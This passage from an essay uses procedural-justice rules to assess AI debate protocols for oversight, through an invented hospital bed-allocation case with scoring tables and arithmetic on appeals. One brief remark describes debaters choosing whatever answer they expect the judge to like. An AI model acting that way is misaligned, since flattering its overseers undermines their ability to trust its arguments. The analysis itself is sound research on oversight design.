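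Their mark for bias suppression could be lower. In the main tests, each debater drafted 16 versions of a speech, and a model standing in for the judge picked the most persuasive one. This worked best when that model was the same as the judge. On questions about a story, the selection made the judge more accurate because it helped the debater with the right answer more than the other debater. On the question of who gets the bed, the same step would select whatever persuades this particular judge, whether or not it is a good reason.

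Open debate might do worse in practice than in the table, because Kenton and colleagues reused debates with assigned sides. A model that knows it will have to debate could instead choose the answer it expects the judge to like, as debaters often did in Carro's 2025 experiment.

#### Unequal roles in prover-estimator debate

The estimator only assigns probabilities to the prover's claims. If the prover argues that the second patient should get the bed, the estimator can assign those claims low probabilities, but no one argues for the first patient.

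The prover also has the harder job when its argument is fragile. The number ρ measures this fragility. If each part of the argument has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. The earlier chain of 100 steps has ρ = 100, and the argument from three sound studies, any one of which would be enough, has ρ = 1. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives an example with ρ = 4, which is the claim that most studies of a drug find that it works, when two thirds of them do.

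With d levels of splitting, an honest prover can guarantee itself an expected reward of at least

1 / ρ^(d+1).

With two levels that is 1 for the three studies, 1/64 for the drug and one in a million for the chain. The chain may be perfectly correct, but the guarantee is worth almost nothing. An honest estimator, on the other hand, can limit what a dishonest prover gains even if the argument isn't stable, so the design sacrifices some true claims in order to keep out false ones. (Three of the researchers found an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which defined stability differently, and corrected it.)

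Criminal trials also treat the two sides unequally on purpose, and most people think this is fair because the same burden of proof applies to every defendant. The comparison is weaker when two patients need the same bed. Many people think it's better to let a guilty person go than to jail an innocent one, but it's hard to say why a mistake that favours one patient should be worse than a mistake that favours the other.

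#### Where the designs do well and badly

The four designs do best on consistency. All of them fail correctability, and three fail representativeness. They only partly meet the accuracy rule, even though their designers cared most about accuracy.

This is probably because researchers need to treat the debaters equally to get a clean measurement, while nobody in these experiments stood to lose anything. Khan and colleagues, for example, used questions about science fiction stories, so a wrong answer harmed no one. The failures in the table are therefore a list of what a hospital would have to add to these protocols, more than a criticism of the research.

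An appeal is easier to add than outside input because it comes after the debate and doesn't change the rest of the design. Outside input affects the question, the permitted answers and the choice of judge.

### Improving one rule can make another worse

Tyler asked whether the rules conflict, and his Chicago data at first suggest that they don't. The correlations among his measures of the rules were nearly all positive and averaged .30. People who said an officer was honest also tended to say he had listened to them.

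But this compares one encounter with another, and some officers may be better at everything. Families with big houses also tend to have expensive cars, yet each family has to decide how much to spend on each. A hospital designing a procedure is like a single family, and may have to choose between rules.

#### Consistency against fitting the case

Tyler's own example is sentencing. Some researchers argue that magistrates can fit a punishment to the individual defendant only if they have wide freedom to be inconsistent. A magistrate who wants to stop two burglars from offending again might send one to a drug clinic and the other to prison. Each sentence may be the best one for that person, but the two men committed the same crime and only one is locked up.

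Suppose the hospital tells its judge to override the queue only when doing so saves at least ten percentage points more lives in expectation. In March the gain is eight points, so the patient who arrived first gets the bed. In June the gain is again eight points, but the second patient's son reports that his mother arrived late only because the ambulance took four hours. If the judge sticks to the rule, it treats the two cases alike but ignores something that seems important. If it makes an exception, it may be unfair to the second patient in March, whose ambulance may also have been late without anyone asking.

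One compromise is to let the judge depart from the rule if she states a reason and the hospital applies that reason to every later case. After June, staff would ask every family about the ambulance. This doesn't help the March family, and after fifty exceptions the rule may be too complicated for anyone to predict its results. It still seems better than either extreme, because the next family can point to the stated reason and ask why it doesn't apply to them.

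#### Appeals against cost and finality

Appeals take time, and neither patient has the bed while this one lasts. The earlier example lets us estimate how much time is worth spending. In it, losers appealed 59% of all verdicts, and appeals cut the share of wrong verdicts from 30% to 22.6%.

Suppose, using made-up figures, that each wrong verdict leads to 0.1 deaths on average, and that each hour of waiting lowers the eventual occupant's chance of survival by two percentage points. Appeals then prevent 0.074 × 0.1 = 0.0074 deaths per case. If an appeal takes h hours, the waiting causes 0.59 × 0.02 × h = 0.0118h deaths per case. These are equal when h is about 0.63, so appeals save lives overall only if they take less than about 38 minutes.

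A second debate between models could easily finish in that time, but a committee that meets the next morning could not. However, fast appeal judges are likely to be other models, which tend to share the first judge's mistakes. In the earlier example with shared mistakes and the same pattern of appeals, appealing slightly increased the number of wrong verdicts, so it wasn't worth even one minute.

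Finality also matters for reasons other than speed. While another appeal is possible, staff can't settle the patient who won the bed, and the other family can't give up on it and look for one elsewhere. The hospital could allow a single appeal with a fixed time limit, but some errors that a second appeal would have caught would then stand.

When verdicts train a model, the main constraint is the number of readings judges must do. Kenton and colleagues note that judging each debate in both orders doubles the amount of judging. Carro and colleagues kept their panels small because supervision has to stay efficient when there are many outputs to check. If a developer can have each debate read only twice, the second reading can use the reversed order, which helps consistency, or a different judge, which helps correctability. Having a different judge read the reversed order would help both somewhat,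 but if the two verdicts disagreed, the developer couldn't tell whether the order or the judge was responsible.

#### Judges with a viewpoint against neutral judges

Representativeness and bias suppression can conflict over who sits on a panel. A disabled patient's likely view of the case is a reason to include her under representativeness, but it counts against her under bias suppression, which favors leaving out anyone whose mind is already made up.

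To avoid choosing judges by the answer key, Khan and colleagues kept 21 of their 30 human judges based on how often the judges agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts. Agreement is a sensible sign of skill when each question has one clear answer.

On the question of the bed, agreement measures whether a judge shares the majority's view. Suppose ten judges take the test, and eight always choose survival while two always choose arrival. Each survival judge agrees with seven of the other nine (78%), and each arrival judge with only one of nine (11%). Any cut-off between those figures removes both arrival judges and leaves a unanimous panel, which the hospital might sincerely describe as reliable. The two judges could stay on the panel if they explained their choices well and the hospital gave those explanations enough weight.

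Carro and colleagues instead recruited judges so that about half started with a false general belief about the topic, which suited their aim of measuring whether debate moves people in both directions. A hospital that copied them would have to decide what to balance. If 80% of the public favours survival, a panel split evenly between the two views treats the answers equally but gives the minority view far more than its share of seats. A panel that mirrors the public gives the minority view very little chance of winning.

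Balancing committed judges may also change little. If a panel of seven has three people who will always choose survival and three who will always choose arrival, the seventh decides every case alone. Commercial arbitration is often similar, with each side naming one arbitrator and those two choosing a third. The party-chosen arbitrators still help, because they can make sure the third understands each side's case.

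Weighting votes by confidence makes this conflict worse on value questions. If one judge chooses arrival with confidence 95 and two choose survival with confidence 45 each, arrival wins 95 to 90. There is some reason to allow this for factual claims, since more confident judges were right more often. On a value question, high confidence may only mean that the judge had decided before the debate began, which the bias suppression rule was meant to prevent.

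The best way to ease the conflict is probably to have people without a stake or a strong view judge, while those with one write to the debaters, propose answers or help set the threshold for overriding the queue. The debaters shouldn't know what the judges believe, and Carro and colleagues kept this from theirs. But this arrangement lets the disabled patient influence only the argument, and she may reasonably want to influence the verdict too.

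### The weights can decide which design wins

When no design does best on every rule, the obvious way for a hospital to compare them is the weighted sum introduced at the start. In the invented Design A, the losing family can appeal to a second judge, but nobody outside the hospital contributes to the debate. In the invented Design B, families and patient groups help write the question and sit on the panel, but the verdict is final. B scores lower than A on bias suppression because some panel members have strong views, and higher on ethicality because the families have agreed to more of what happens.

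| Rule | Design A | Design B | Tyler's weight, courts | Tyler's weight, everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Representativeness | .2 | 1 | .15 | .17 |
| Consistency | .9 | .9 | .04 | .04 |
| Bias suppression | .8 | .5 | .13 | .07 |
| Accuracy | .6 | .6 | .26 | .17 |
| Correctability | 1 | 0 | .25 | .14 |
| Ethicality | .5 | .8 | .20 | .21 |
| Total with court weights | .68 | .57 | | |
| Total with everyone's weights | .47 | .51 | | |

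A wins with the weights from people who had been to court, and B wins with the weights from Tyler's whole sample. Nothing about the designs has changed. (The weights in each column don't add up to 1, because Tyler's analysis included other features as well. Rescaling them changes the totals but not which design wins.)

To see what drives the result, subtract B's total from A's. Consistency and accuracy drop out because the designs score the same on both, and the rest is

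A − B = w(correctability) + 0.3 w(bias) − 0.8 w(representativeness) − 0.3 w(ethicality).

With the court weights this is .25 + .039 − .12 − .06 = .109. With everyone's weights it is .14 + .021 − .136 − .063 = −.038. Most of the change comes from correctability. B would also win with the court weights if correctability's weight were below about .14 instead of .25, and the correctability weights are the most doubtful ones in Tyler's survey.

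The hospital could also use Tyler's weights for disputes, since the two families in the bed debate want opposite things. Those weights are nearly .4 for representation and only .08 for correctability, so B wins by almost .3. The debate can fairly be compared to either a court or a dispute, so a manager who prefers appeals can choose the first comparison and one who prefers outside input can choose the second.

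The table also depends on how Tyler's measures are matched to Leventhal's rules. It leaves honesty and effort to be fair out of bias suppression. Adding their weights gives bias suppression a weight of .60 in both columns, and A then wins with both sets of weights, by 1.05 to .80 for courts and .90 to .78 for everyone. If honesty goes under ethicality instead and effort is left out, the winners are the same as in the table.

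#### What the totals leave out

Tyler's coefficients don't measure how much each rule matters morally. The coefficient for bias may be small partly because few respondents reported any bias, and that gives a hospital no reason to care less about it. If everyone in a town approved of a biased court, the coefficient there might be zero, but the court would still be unfair to the people it was biased against.

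The direction of cause is also uncertain, as Tyler warns in a footnote. A driver who thinks the officer treated him fairly may therefore remember the officer as more polite. And the coefficients apply to standard deviations in survey answers, so multiplying them by invented scores between 0 and 1 mixes two scales.

A better survey could fix some of this, but a total would still let a high score on one rule hide complete failure on another. B scores perfectly on representativeness and gets .57 overall with the court weights, even though a family that can prove the verdict came from the wrong patient's notes has no way to challenge it.

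### Minimum thresholds

The alternative is to set a minimum score for each rule and reject any design that falls below any of them. The accountability for reasonableness framework, which hospitals use to set priorities, works much like this. All four of its conditions must hold, so a health service that keeps its reasons secret can't make up for it with an excellent appeals process.

With a minimum of .1 on every rule, Design A passes and Design B fails because it has no appeals. With a minimum of .3, both fail, since A scores only .2 on representativeness. The hospital then has to improve one of them on the rules where it falls below the minimum. It might add a page from each family and a seat for a former patient to Design A, and put a time limit on the appeals to offset these additions. The result, Design C, would score .9 on consistency, .7 on bias suppression and ethicality, and .6 on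 representativeness, accuracy and correctability.

| | Design A | Design B | Design C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest score on any rule | .2 | 0 | .6 |
| Total with court weights | .68 | .57 | .66 |
| Total with everyone's weights | .47 | .51 | .52 |
| Passes a minimum of .5 | no | no | yes |

With the court weights, A's total is still about .01 higher than C's, although A takes little account of the families' views. With a minimum of .5, C wins. A minimum also gives a losing family a specific complaint that the hospital has to answer, such as "You gave us no way to appeal." Hardly anyone would think to complain that a weighted total was too low.

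Using thresholds still requires choosing how much weight each rule gets. A hospital that requires .5 for representativeness and nothing for correctability accepts B and rejects A, and the reverse requirement accepts A and rejects B. Thresholds can also make small differences decisive. If two assessors read the same transcripts and one scores a design at .48 and the other at .52, a threshold of .5 fails or passes the design depending on who scored it. Thresholds alone give a design no credit for exceeding them.

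Using both methods avoids some of these problems. The hospital could first reject any design that falls below a minimum on any rule, with each minimum set low enough that assessors would rarely disagree about whether a design meets it. It could then compare the remaining designs by their totals under several sets of weights, and examine the choice more closely if the highest-scoring design changes with the weights.

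All four published designs would fail at the first step because none of them has an appeal process. If the hospital added a good one to each, only the human panel would fail no rule, since the other three would still give affected people no part in the decision. The panel partly meets the representativeness rule because it included people who held opposing beliefs about topics such as supersonic aircraft. To meet the rule to the same degree when allocating the bed, the hospital would have to recruit people who disagree about the queue.
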